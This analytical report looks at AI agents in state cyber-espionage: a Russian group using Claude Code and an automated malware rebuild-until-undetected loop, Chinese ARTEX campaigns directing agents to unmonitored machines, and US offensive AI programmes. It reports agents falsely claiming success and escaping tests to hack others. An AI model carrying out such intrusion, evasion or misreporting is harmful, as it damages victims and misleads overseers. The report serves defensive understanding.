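The group's largest known theft of personal data was from a technology authority of a North African government, far from the war. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. It also took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

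### AI at each stage

At the start of an operation, AI identified the email and remote access systems that a target used and compiled lists of people to deceive. Other automated workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for people who fell for them. The operators stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' "skills", files of instructions that tell Claude Code how to do a recurring job.

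During some of the break-ins, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks under the operators' direction. It then extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. To maintain the group's access, AI registered the attackers' own devices with the victims' organisations, so they looked like employees' machines. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

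Agents ran this operation, although Anthropic notes that a person still made each targeting decision. Microsoft had written in March 2026 that, in the common uses of AI it saw, people controlled both the choice of targets and the deployment of attack tools. GTG-20006 kept control of the targeting but automated much of the deployment. Anthropic does not estimate what share of the group's work AI did or how often the AI failed, so the case does not show whether agents had become more reliable since the Chinese campaign a year earlier.

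### The detect-and-rebuild loop

Security products recognise much malware by its signature, a pattern that analysts have extracted from an earlier sample. A spy agency may spend months building a custom tool and use it quietly until a security firm obtains a copy and publishes a signature. The signature helps protect later targets and makes the tool much less useful, so the agency needs time and skilled labour to alter or replace it.

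GTG-20006 gave this work to agents. Some of them checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If a product detected it, agents worked out which part had triggered the detection, changed that part, rebuilt the program and checked again. The group had designed them to continue until no product detected it. The finished version then went to a disposable server, from which victims' computers would download it.

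Anthropic does not report how long the loop ran, how many rebuilds it included, or how long each one took. Microsoft dates the group's AI-supported operations to February 2026, and Anthropic's cases end in August, so the loop could have run for a few days or for months. Anthropic also describes what the group built the agents to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of how often they succeeded.

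Microsoft's findings provide some support for this. The company saw the group rapidly rework its main Windows malware. Comments in a second program referred to Microsoft's detection signatures and explained particular evasive choices. Microsoft thought the comments' style might indicate that AI had written the code. These findings are good evidence that somebody was revising the malware to defeat specific detections, but they cannot show that AI agents did so without help.

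### How much of the cost moves to the defender

If an attacker can rebuild malware with almost no effort, a new signature no longer delays them for long. The security firm still has to find a sample, analyse it and distribute the signature, while the attacker's AI agents prepare the next version. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders" and that capable attackers can now get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them. It rightly adds "at least in theory", because nobody has published how long each side takes.

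The argument also applies mainly to signatures. Defenders can look at what a program does, and spyware must survive a restart, collect information and send it out, however many times an agent rewrites its code. Most of the alerts that Microsoft recommends for this campaign respond to behaviour, such as a program interfering with security scans or reading saved passwords from a browser.

Malware can sometimes evade behavioural detection too. One of the group's programs avoided a type of web request that would have triggered one of Microsoft's behavioural alerts. Agents could presumably test for such alerts as well, at least with products that the attackers can install on their own machines. Testing against a system that compares events across a whole organisation would be harder, because the agents would need a realistic copy of that organisation.

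Some of the group's malware also stopped security updates on infected computers, so that they would not receive new signatures. This suggests that the operators did not rely on rebuilding alone. Rebuilding the malware protects future attacks, but a signature published later can still detect a copy already on a victim's machine.

The group's main way in was device code phishing, which abuses a sign-in method meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The victim enters a code on a genuine Microsoft page and unknowingly approves the attacker's login. Much of the email theft therefore did not depend on undetected malware. Microsoft advises organisations to block the sign-in method wherever they do not need it, and this defence works however quickly the attacker can rewrite malware.

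The loop therefore probably does the most damage to organisations that rely on ordinary antivirus software and have nobody to investigate suspicious behaviour. A small supplier of drone parts could well be one of them. A ministry with a good security team suffers less damage, but it also has to spend more on analysis as signatures become less reliable.

Rebuilding the malware did not require Anthropic's strongest models. The company found Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in its cyber cases, but did not specify which version rebuilt the malware. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable families, and the only misuse of them in the report was one case of copying. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That may be right, but a company can only count the misuse it detects. The use of less capable models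 is the more worrying finding, because open-weight models tend to catch up with those models first, and no developer monitors how open-weight models are used.

### Which Russian service?

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft believes that Storm-2945, a branch of the group, ran the hotel campaign. Microsoft bases this on similarities with another branch's device code phishing, on how the attackers took email and approached people through messaging apps, and on a strong resemblance between the victims.

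Anthropic is more cautious, calling its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard. Its own evidence is that one operator, who used the name JackPoterz, spoke Russian, and that the methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) is similarly cautious.

Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its agreement with Anthropic on the SVR is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. But the two companies had different material, since Microsoft examined the malware and the affected networks while Anthropic had its logs. Microsoft found the main Windows program running under a false name that closely matches CloudSyncSvc, an item on Anthropic's list of the group's malware. Anthropic also published indicators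 of compromise this time, after critics had noted their absence in the Chinese case. The evidence for AI's role is therefore stronger than in the campaign of September 2025.

ReliaQuest, a security firm that reported part of the hotel campaign in July, thought the methods resembled those of APT28, the military intelligence group linked to LAMEHUG. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* also reports that Microsoft acknowledged similarities with an APT28 operation it had disclosed in April, but still attributed the campaign to Storm-2945. Both firms think the methods point to Russian intelligence, but they disagree about which service was responsible. ReliaQuest also saw traffic from law firms, hospitals, banks and retailers, and concluded that the attackers wanted business travellers in general. Anthropic's account suggests the traffic was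 this varied because the group collected data on everyone and then searched it for the people it wanted.

### Sophistication as a clue

Investigators have long treated custom tools and many simultaneous victims as signs that a state was behind an operation, because few others could afford the staff. Anthropic now argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Google had given a similar warning, which Townsend covered the day before Anthropic's report appeared.

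Anthropic's best evidence is a French-speaking activist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 organisations, many of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including people's political opinions. With this and older stolen data, the activist built a dark web service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so it appeared to come from Anthropic's legitimate customers. Anthropic draws the same lesson from criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang and from a Chinese group, including two students, that searched for zero-days.

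These cases show that one person can now do work that would once have looked like a team's. They are weaker evidence that one person can do everything a state can. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, so much of what it calls sophistication is the amount of labour involved. It also judges that these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but this is expert opinion and isn't based on a measured comparison.

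Microsoft and Anthropic attributed the Russian campaign partly by considering who would want to target these victims, and Anthropic thinks intent now distinguishes states from other attackers better than skill does. Few criminals, for example, would spend days studying a drone's vision system. But investigators usually can't determine intent until they know what the intruder took, and early in an attack they may have little evidence besides the quality of the tools. A government that still assumes only a rival state could have built those tools might then blame the wrong party.

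## China, October 2026: the ARTEX campaign against 200 organisations

On 17 October 2026, a Chinese espionage group began using AI agents against foreign ministries and defence and telephone companies. Within 11 days it had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). CrowdStrike, an American security firm, calls the group Vapor Panda.

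The Claude Code campaign a year earlier had about 30 targets, and its operators had to build their own agent framework and get past Anthropic's safeguards. Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a framework that anyone could download for free until shortly before the campaign, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model.

The targets in one European country included the presidency, the prime minister's office, the foreign ministry, and defence, justice, finance and intelligence bodies. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also lists 19 American organisations in medicine, semiconductors, defence, nuclear energy and finance, along with telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. CrowdStrike says the group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably got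 into a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East.

CrowdStrike first identified Vapor Panda in 2021 and had not seen it use AI before. CrowdStrike thinks the group's job is still to gain access to networks, and that ARTEX let a small team pursue more networks.

The attribution rests on CrowdStrike alone. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) found no confirmation from a government or a victim. The operator wrote in Chinese, and the instructions carried timestamps in China Standard Time, which suggests a Chinese speaker but not necessarily one working for the state. The malware and the targets are better evidence of state involvement. The group installed BLOODALCHEMY, a program that maintains access to a computer and is derived from a tool Chinese espionage groups have used for years. Its targets also included a dozen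 government ministries, whose files would be of little use to most criminals.

### How ARTEX divides the work

ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses. A main agent hands work to planning agents, which decide what to try, and to working agents, which try it. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents share a graph, a linked record of facts, findings and goals.

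Suppose a working agent finds a mail server that runs old software and adds this fact to the graph. A planning agent reads it and sets a new goal of getting into the server, which another working agent attempts. If the attempt fails, the failure also goes into the graph, and the planning agents choose a different route. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes agents that worked on web applications, cloud accounts, email and remote access in parallel and switched when one route was blocked.

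The framework behind the Claude Code campaign kept a similar record, but ARTEX was available to anyone. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that an account named Autumn-27 released ARTEX earlier in 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer.

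### What the operator still decided

The attackers controlled ARTEX from a server that intermittently exposed their tools, target lists and agent transcripts to the internet. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts, in which a label marks the instructions that came from a person.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the operator picked the targets and set the goals, while the model chose the commands. The operator also stepped in at decision points. Some instructions told the agents to plant web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server. Others told them to extract administrators' passwords or list which computers had security sensors. This was therefore an agent-run operation, like the Claude Code campaign. It is unclear how often the operator intervened, and therefore whether each target needed fewer human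 decisions than the four to six that Anthropic estimated in 2025.

At a global pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to find Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's sensor for detecting suspicious behaviour on a computer. The agents could then work on those machines without having to defeat Falcon. The story helps CrowdStrike sell Falcon, but it is plausible because any sensible intruder would prefer an unmonitored machine.

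The operator also gave the agents stolen material. For an attack on a Greek government body, they received a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained authentication keys that the organisation had apparently never replaced. An agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. In one user's sent mail, it found settings for the internal network's remote access system. It combined these with another key, which the operator said came from a May 2024 email leak, and gained access to the network.

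An agent without an existing collection of leaked files could not have done this. A spy service that has collected such files for years has an advantage over a newcomer with the same free software. Agents make old collections more useful because they can try every stolen key against every target.

### Mostly old weaknesses

The other break-ins also depended on familiar mistakes. At the pharmaceutical company, an agent combined a flaw in the login system, which accepted unsigned credentials, with a known type of web flaw to reach an administrator's account. Another organisation had left a service for managing its software accessible without a password. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said that only the speed and scale of the agents' activity were new.

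Two attacks outside the campaign show that this may not last. Both used zero-days, so installing every available patch would not have stopped them. In September 2026, an AI agent used two zero-days in ticketing software to break into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which helps organisations fix security flaws. The agent went from first access to full control of the server in 12 minutes. BleepingComputer later reported that the tool was ARTEX. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes the other attack, in which agents run by Cairn, a similar framework, used a zero-day in an AI application for medical imaging after a day of failed attempts.

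### Nine victims or 140

CrowdStrike's counts of Vapor Panda's successes differ by a factor of about 15.

| Organisations | What CrowdStrike found |
|---|---|
| More than 200 | The group targeted them |
| About 140 (70%) | Confirmed compromise, or evidence that gave "moderate confidence" of an intrusion |
| 9 | Confirmed activity inside the network after entry |
| At least 12 others | Password guessing or scanning for credentials |

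The 70% figure comes from a comment to CyberScoop, published in Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*. The headline says the group compromised 140 targets and omits the moderate-confidence qualifier.

The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. A working password or a planted web shell is evidence that an intruder got in, even if they have not yet done anything with it. A group that collects access for later use would have many such victims after 11 days.

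The exposed server held records of attacks on many organisations, but CrowdStrike normally needs its own sensors in a network, or the victim's help, to confirm what happened inside it. The operator had steered agents towards machines without those sensors, so CrowdStrike would have seen least where the agents were most active. The true number of organisations with activity after entry is therefore probably higher than nine.

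The 140 figure could be too high, because some of the evidence probably comes from the agents' transcripts, and agents sometimes report success when they have failed, as Claude did in 2025. A 70% success rate would also be unusual. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers using Cairn got access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. Microsoft said that most attempts by another Chinese group with ARTEX failed. Until CrowdStrike explains how it graded the evidence, nine is a reliable minimum and 140 is a rough estimate.

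### Speed and cost

Meyers told Kapko that over the past 15 years attackers working by hand had typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500, about 37 times as high.

Each break-in was not necessarily 37 times faster. If the 1,500 commands an hour came from the whole operation and the agents spread them evenly over 200 targets, each target received between seven and eight an hour, fewer than a person concentrating on one network would send. The gain would then be in breadth, because one operator could keep 200 attacks going. If the agents sent all 1,500 to a single victim, that intrusion moved much faster than a person could type. Meyers talked of spreading the activity across 200 targets, which fits the first reading better, but he did not say exactly what the figure covers. The figure also doesn't show how many commands were useful, since an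 agent might try a hundred wrong ones before the right one.

CrowdStrike also reported that the planning agents in a single intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write, and 1.4 billion of them are roughly a billion English words. Much of this was probably repeated text, because an agent typically rereads its record before each decision. If a planning agent read 100,000 tokens each time, the total would cover 14,000 decisions.

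This amount of reading is surprisingly cheap. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million input tokens for its V3.2 model, and a tenth of that for text its service had recently processed. At the full price, 1.4 billion tokens would cost:

1,400 million × $0.28 per million = $392

If the discount applied to all of the text, the bill would be about $39. The version that Vapor Panda used and the price it paid are unknown, but even at ten times the full price, the planning would have cost less than $4,000. These figures exclude the working agents, the text that the models wrote, and a second commercial model that the group used, but most targets probably needed far less planning than this one. If all 200 had needed as much, the planning would have cost about $78,000 at the full price, which is less than many American companies pay one experienced penetration tester for a year.

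Meyers's remark that such a campaign costs the attackers "very little" therefore seems right, at least about the cost of the AI. The attackers also have to pay for the operator's time, the servers and the specialists who read the stolen documents. Those specialists may now be the bottleneck for an espionage service, unless it gives their work to AI too.

### Other groups with the same tools

Another Chinese group used ARTEX at scale before Vapor Panda did. Eight days before CrowdStrike's report, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed similar activity to Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. CrowdStrike says the two campaigns are separate.

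Storm-0940's main success came through ConnectWise, an American company whose Cloud Backup service copies its customers' Microsoft 365 data. Customers had given the backup application broad access to their accounts, so the group could use stolen credentials for the service to enter their systems. In some of them, AI agents then mapped the organisation, changed the application's credentials to keep access, and altered highly privileged accounts. Several times, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

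Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in its cloud, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, places that peak in a four-day password-guessing campaign against 327 accounts at eight organisations, just before the ConnectWise attack. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 attempts in that campaign, all of them failures. Attackers have guessed passwords with simple scripts for decades, and doing it quickly doesn't require a language model. The three hours are a better sign of what agents add than the sign-in rate, because gaining privileges in an unfamiliar network takes a series of decisions.

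Microsoft did not disclose how many ConnectWise customers the group compromised, and it cautioned that a successful login does not prove that anyone stole data.

Criminals and unidentified attackers were using the same software. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign that ended in data theft. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counted at least three groups using Cairn, some of them to steal money. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, also reported attacks using Cairn on semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). PentAGI, Strix and CyberStrikeAI are free tools of the same kind.

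On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on defending against the whole family of frameworks. In mid-November, Google disclosed that hackers had used an AI hacking tool to break into a target in the American aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). Reed (2026) pointed out in *Google Threat Intelligence Group Finds Multiple Cyber Attacks Using Pentesting AI* that Google has not published a count of intrusions involving such frameworks.

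CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with a day of the month left. Two months are too few to establish a trend, and analysts who have just learned to recognise ARTEX will find it more often. But better detection alone is a hard way to explain why several firms with different customers reported the same tools within a few weeks. CrowdStrike expects more Chinese groups to adopt such frameworks within a year.

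### When nobody can close the account

An account ban like Anthropic's in 2025 cannot stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private servers. It is unclear whether Vapor Panda did so. A large model needs expensive hardware, and the group may have paid for DeepSeek's online service instead. DeepSeek could then have noticed the traffic and closed the accounts, but the group could have moved to another company that hosts the same model, or to its own servers. ARTEX works with any model, so the switch should not take long. A ban would have delayed the group by perhaps a few days, whereas the operators of the Claude Code campaign lost the model they had built their system around.

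The second model is a more promising place to intervene because it was a commercial model that the group used by subscription. Its developer may have had logs of the campaign, but CrowdStrike could not identify the model and so could not tell the developer what to look for. The group's use of a second model suggests that DeepSeek did not meet all its needs. The attacker who used ARTEX against South Korean banks also ran Claude agents. As long as closed models remain better at some tasks, their developers can deny attackers something of value, though less of it as open-weight models improve.

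Attackers can also get around the bans on closed models. According to Reed's summary of Google's November findings, some criminals steal companies' credentials for AI services, and others resell access to powerful models through underground services known as LLM Mixers. Closing a stolen account may hurt the legitimate business that owns it while the attacker buys access to another account.

Withdrawing a framework has even less effect. On 8 October, after the attacks on banks, ARTEX's developer condemned the misuse, denied responsibility and announced that the project would become closed source, with no further public versions. Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later. Copies already downloaded still worked, and Cairn and the others were still available. Legitimate testers also use these tools. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study by the security firm NorForge, found many apparently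 authorised security tests among the Cairn control panels that users had left exposed online. A ban on publishing such frameworks would therefore take a useful tool from defenders, while attackers kept their copies.

### What defenders can still see

Investigators did not have an AI company's logs, the kind of evidence behind almost everything known about the Claude Code campaign. They got some of the missing information because attackers were careless. CrowdStrike read Vapor Panda's transcripts because the controlling server was exposed, and Snorre found more than 20 open Cairn panels that probably belonged to attackers. The panels showed how they chose targets and directed agents. Attackers can easily secure their servers and panels, and the reports give them a reason to.

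They cannot so easily hide what agents do to a victim. Google has found that automated tools work faster but less stealthily and leave noisy traces, as Otto reported. The agent that broke into the Dutch institute sent more than 450,000 requests and produced 2,500 scripts. ARTEX also leaves its name in some of the files and accounts it creates. Defenders can search for that name, but anyone with the source code can change it.

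The instruction to avoid Falcon shows where such traces go unnoticed. Companies often put sensors on employees' laptops but not on internal servers, network equipment and old Linux machines. Trent argues that agents with this instruction will gather on the machines without sensors, so monitoring those systems is a direct countermeasure. Trent also suggests watching for unusually heavy use of language models, but this would help fewer organisations because a victim cannot see how many tokens an attacker uses elsewhere. It works for AI providers and for companies whose own model accounts an attacker has stolen.

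When an attacker can gain privileged access in under three hours, an analyst who reads the alert the next morning is too late. Microsoft said the rate of sign-in attempts left defenders little time to respond, but automatic defences coped with that part of the attack. Nearly 98% of the responses were account lockouts, which worked because a program can easily recognise repeated wrong passwords. The entry through ConnectWise looked like normal activity by a trusted application, and no lockout stopped it. ConnectWise had to shut down several services on 17 October and was only beginning to restore them four days later.

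## The United States and its allies: AI in their own hacking programmes

Most documented campaigns that used AI agents come from China and Russia, but American, British and Israeli agencies also break into foreign computers. Their use of AI for this work is much harder to document. Public evidence shows a lot of development and very little confirmed use, though China has accused the United States of going further.

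### Deployed: much hacking, little visible AI

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks. In *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, Matishak called this the most public acknowledgement yet of the role of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, in major operations. The command had also disrupted Iranian missile defences during the bombing of nuclear sites in June 2025. Caine and President Trump hinted that it helped to black out Caracas in January 2026, during the capture of Venezuela's president, but Caine did not credit AI for any of these results.

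Admiral Brad Cooper, an American commander, said that "AI war planning" had helped his forces find and engage targets quickly in the Iran war, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*. He was describing the use of AI to choose what to bomb, so his statement is not evidence about its use in hacking.

The clearest case among US allies is Israel's tracking of Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, before it killed him in an airstrike. Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years before the killing, and one of them showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked their cars. An unnamed official told the Financial Times that Israel used AI tools to sort the mass of data it was collecting on Iran's leaders (Berman, 2026, *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*). This analysis helped the military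 track Khamenei to the meeting where the airstrike killed him, but there is no sign that AI helped Israel hack the cameras.

That access took years to build and lost much of its value within hours. Uren's *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (2026) explains that bombing disrupts the routines such surveillance depends on, and that Iran shut down its internet about four hours into the attack.

Britain's National Cyber Force is a partnership between the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It carries out operations every day, according to Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, the military command that oversees British cyber work. Forces News lists disrupting terrorist groups and countering state disinformation among its known tasks. Nobody has publicly documented a British attack that used AI. Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has described an AI project,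 but it is a defensive "cyber shield" (CyberScoop, *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’*).

### Under development: agents, contracts and a larger budget

Cyber Command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in the 2026 fiscal year and $138 million for 2027, according to budget documents cited in Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). The documents say the money is needed to process data and respond to threats faster than people can. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, was responsible for both attack and defence, although the budget wording sounds mostly defensive. He told Axios that the command was building systems in which operators could switch between models, including open-source Chinese ones (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

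The Army has a more explicit plan. Its cyber command is developing a platform codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, according to documents it circulated to potential contractors, which Biddle (2026) describes in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. The documents call for agents that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and identify and neutralise targets, and they describe the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently. If a person had to approve that step, the operation would be agent-run; otherwise, it could be unattended. The documents are good evidence of what the Army wants, but they do not show that anyone has built the platform.

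Private companies are competing for this work. Twenty, a start-up founded in 2024, signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million in the summer of 2025 to help American military hackers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). In a press release that November, Twenty (2025) said that it builds and deploys "agentic, end-to-end systems" for the whole course of an offensive operation. The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* quotes its chief executive, Joseph Lin, as saying that its founders wanted to "industrialize cyber warfare". By June 2026 investors betting on future contracts valued the company at $1 billion, but Lin declined to give Axios details of its government work (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026). Twenty sells the systems it says it has deployed,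 and its statement does not show whether anyone has used them against a real target.

The use of Claude Mythos by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, belongs under development for now, because it is unclear whether the model has been used in a live operation. Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that only selected organisations could use. In April 2026 two sources told Axios that the NSA was using it, but did not make clear what for (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* cites a later Financial Times report that the agency had moved from checking its own systems to exploring offensive uses. Semafor went further, writing that the agency was reportedly using the model for hacking.

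Israel's top cyberdefence official, by contrast, was still seeking access to such models in May to find weaknesses in Israeli government systems, according to Nextgov's *Iran’s hackers are coordinating more closely, Israel’s top cyberdefense official says* (2026). Israel's military hackers may have had other arrangements.

### Alleged: the Asian Winter Games

On 15 April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list. The police accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February, as well as energy, transport, water and telephone networks in the surrounding province. If their account is right, the NSA was using AI agents seven months before the Claude Code campaign.

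The claim about AI came from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360, which took part in the investigation. He said that some of the attack code was clearly AI-generated and that the attackers had used agents to create large numbers of "digital hackers", which probed many targets and wrote their own tools. *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) reports his remarks but does not include a sample of the code or describe the features that made it look AI-generated. Google did describe such features when it reported a zero-day exploit that a model had probably helped to write. Zhou also cited speeds beyond human ability, but ordinary scripts had reached such speeds decades earlier.

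The attack statistics are not much help either. Investigators counted 270,000 attacks on the Games, but that total does not distinguish serious intrusions from routine scans. Ma and Yuan report that 63.24% of the attacks investigators identified came from the United States. But the police also said the NSA had hidden behind rented servers in Europe and Asia. Attacks from those servers would presumably be counted under other countries, so the American share is weak evidence about the NSA's role.

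China gave more detail than usual by naming individuals. It typically releases no technical details with such accusations, according to The Record's *China accuses NSA of launching cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games*, and the NSA did not respond to the outlet's questions. The general accusation is plausible because the United States has the means to attack such an event. The claim about AI agents is much weaker because it depends on the word of a company that worked with the police.

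Chinese officials have since been more careful in what they say about AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The first report of the NSA's access to Mythos had come out five months earlier, so this was an obvious occasion to accuse the agency. Chen may have had no evidence, or he may have had some and wanted to keep it secret.

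### Why one side's operations fill the record

American companies published most of what is known about the Chinese and Russian campaigns. CrowdStrike and Microsoft see attacks mainly on their customers' networks, and those customers are unlikely to include an Iranian air defence unit or a Chinese ministry. A Western firm that found an allied operation would also have reasons to keep quiet, since exposing it could lose the firm government contracts and help a hostile state.

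AI companies' misuse reports can also miss government operations, because they describe customers caught breaking the company's rules, and an agency that uses a model under an agreement with the developer may not be breaking any. By April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had arrangements for classified government work. If an American agency ran an operation like the Claude Code campaign on such a system, a public misuse report would probably not mention it.

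Chinese firms fill some of the gap. One of them, 360, says it has identified 60 foreign hacking groups. An expert quoted in *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) said that a group called NightEagle, whose activity originated in the United States, targets Chinese AI and semiconductor companies and read one victim's email for nearly a year. These reports have the opposite bias. 360 works with Chinese investigators and sells defences against the attacks it describes, and Feng's article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper.

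The US government has become more willing to claim successes, as a Lawfare article on the Venezuelan and Iranian operations points out. But Trump and Caine described what the attacks achieved and said little about the tools used.

Comparing the United States with China means comparing American plans with Chinese operations. The United States publishes budget requests, its generals speak at trade conferences, and contractors' documents leak. Much less is public about Chinese plans, although Uren's newsletter summarises an analysis of procurement documents in which the Chinese military seeks AI to improve its cyber operations.

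This evidence does not show who leads. Chinese groups have run more of the documented campaigns with agents, but that count depends partly on who gets caught. Vapor Panda, for example, left its server exposed. American agencies have access to stronger models, but that does not show how well they use them. Restraint, slow procurement or good concealment could equally well explain why no American campaign like ARTEX is known.

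### The pressure to deploy early

This uncertainty could make states less cautious. Suppose two rival spy services each have an agent that behaves well in 95 tests out of 100 and attacks the wrong network in the other five. Both would prefer to spend another year fixing their agents. But if one waits while the other deploys, the service that waits may lose access to networks its rival is already inside. If the rival waits too, deploying first brings an advantage. Each service therefore has a reason to deploy regardless of what it expects the other to do, even though both would be safer if both waited.

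An agreement to delay using AI agents would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but an agent framework is software that a state can copy and hide on any server. A state could prove that a rival uses agents by catching one, but if it caught none, it still would not know whether the rival was keeping to the agreement.

Secrecy also removes a safeguard, because outside researchers cannot test a classified weapon and embarrass its developer as they can with a commercial model. The public could debate ECHOTRIBBLE only because a journalist obtained the documents. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that it was "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats, because AI systems had already knowingly attacked unintended targets.

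There are signs of this pressure. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes an earlier Army roadmap under which semi-autonomous agents were expected by 2033. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October 2026 an Army task force had planned a defensive team made up entirely of agents. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the government promises to use agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told a conference that defensive agents might in future respond to intruders without a human operator. DefenseScoop points out that the Army asked companies for such agents after several AI developers disclosed that their own agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations.

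Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said its main lesson was the need to "determine risk acceptance" for agents. Breaking Defense took this to mean that a fast enough threat might force the military to let agents make high-stakes decisions alone. According to the analysis in Uren's newsletter, Chinese officials also worry that their chain of command could not keep up in a real battle, which is partly why Beijing wants AI to speed up military decisions.

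None of this shows that the United States or an ally has deployed an agent it knew to be unsafe.

### Reasons to hold back

Spy services have their own reasons to be cautious, because an unreliable agent can ruin an operation. An agent that made an easily detected mistake in Tehran's camera network could have undone years of Israeli work. RUSI's *UK Cyber Effects Network* quotes the principles of Britain's National Cyber Force, which says its operations must be accountable, precise and calibrated. An agent that invents results would struggle to be precise.

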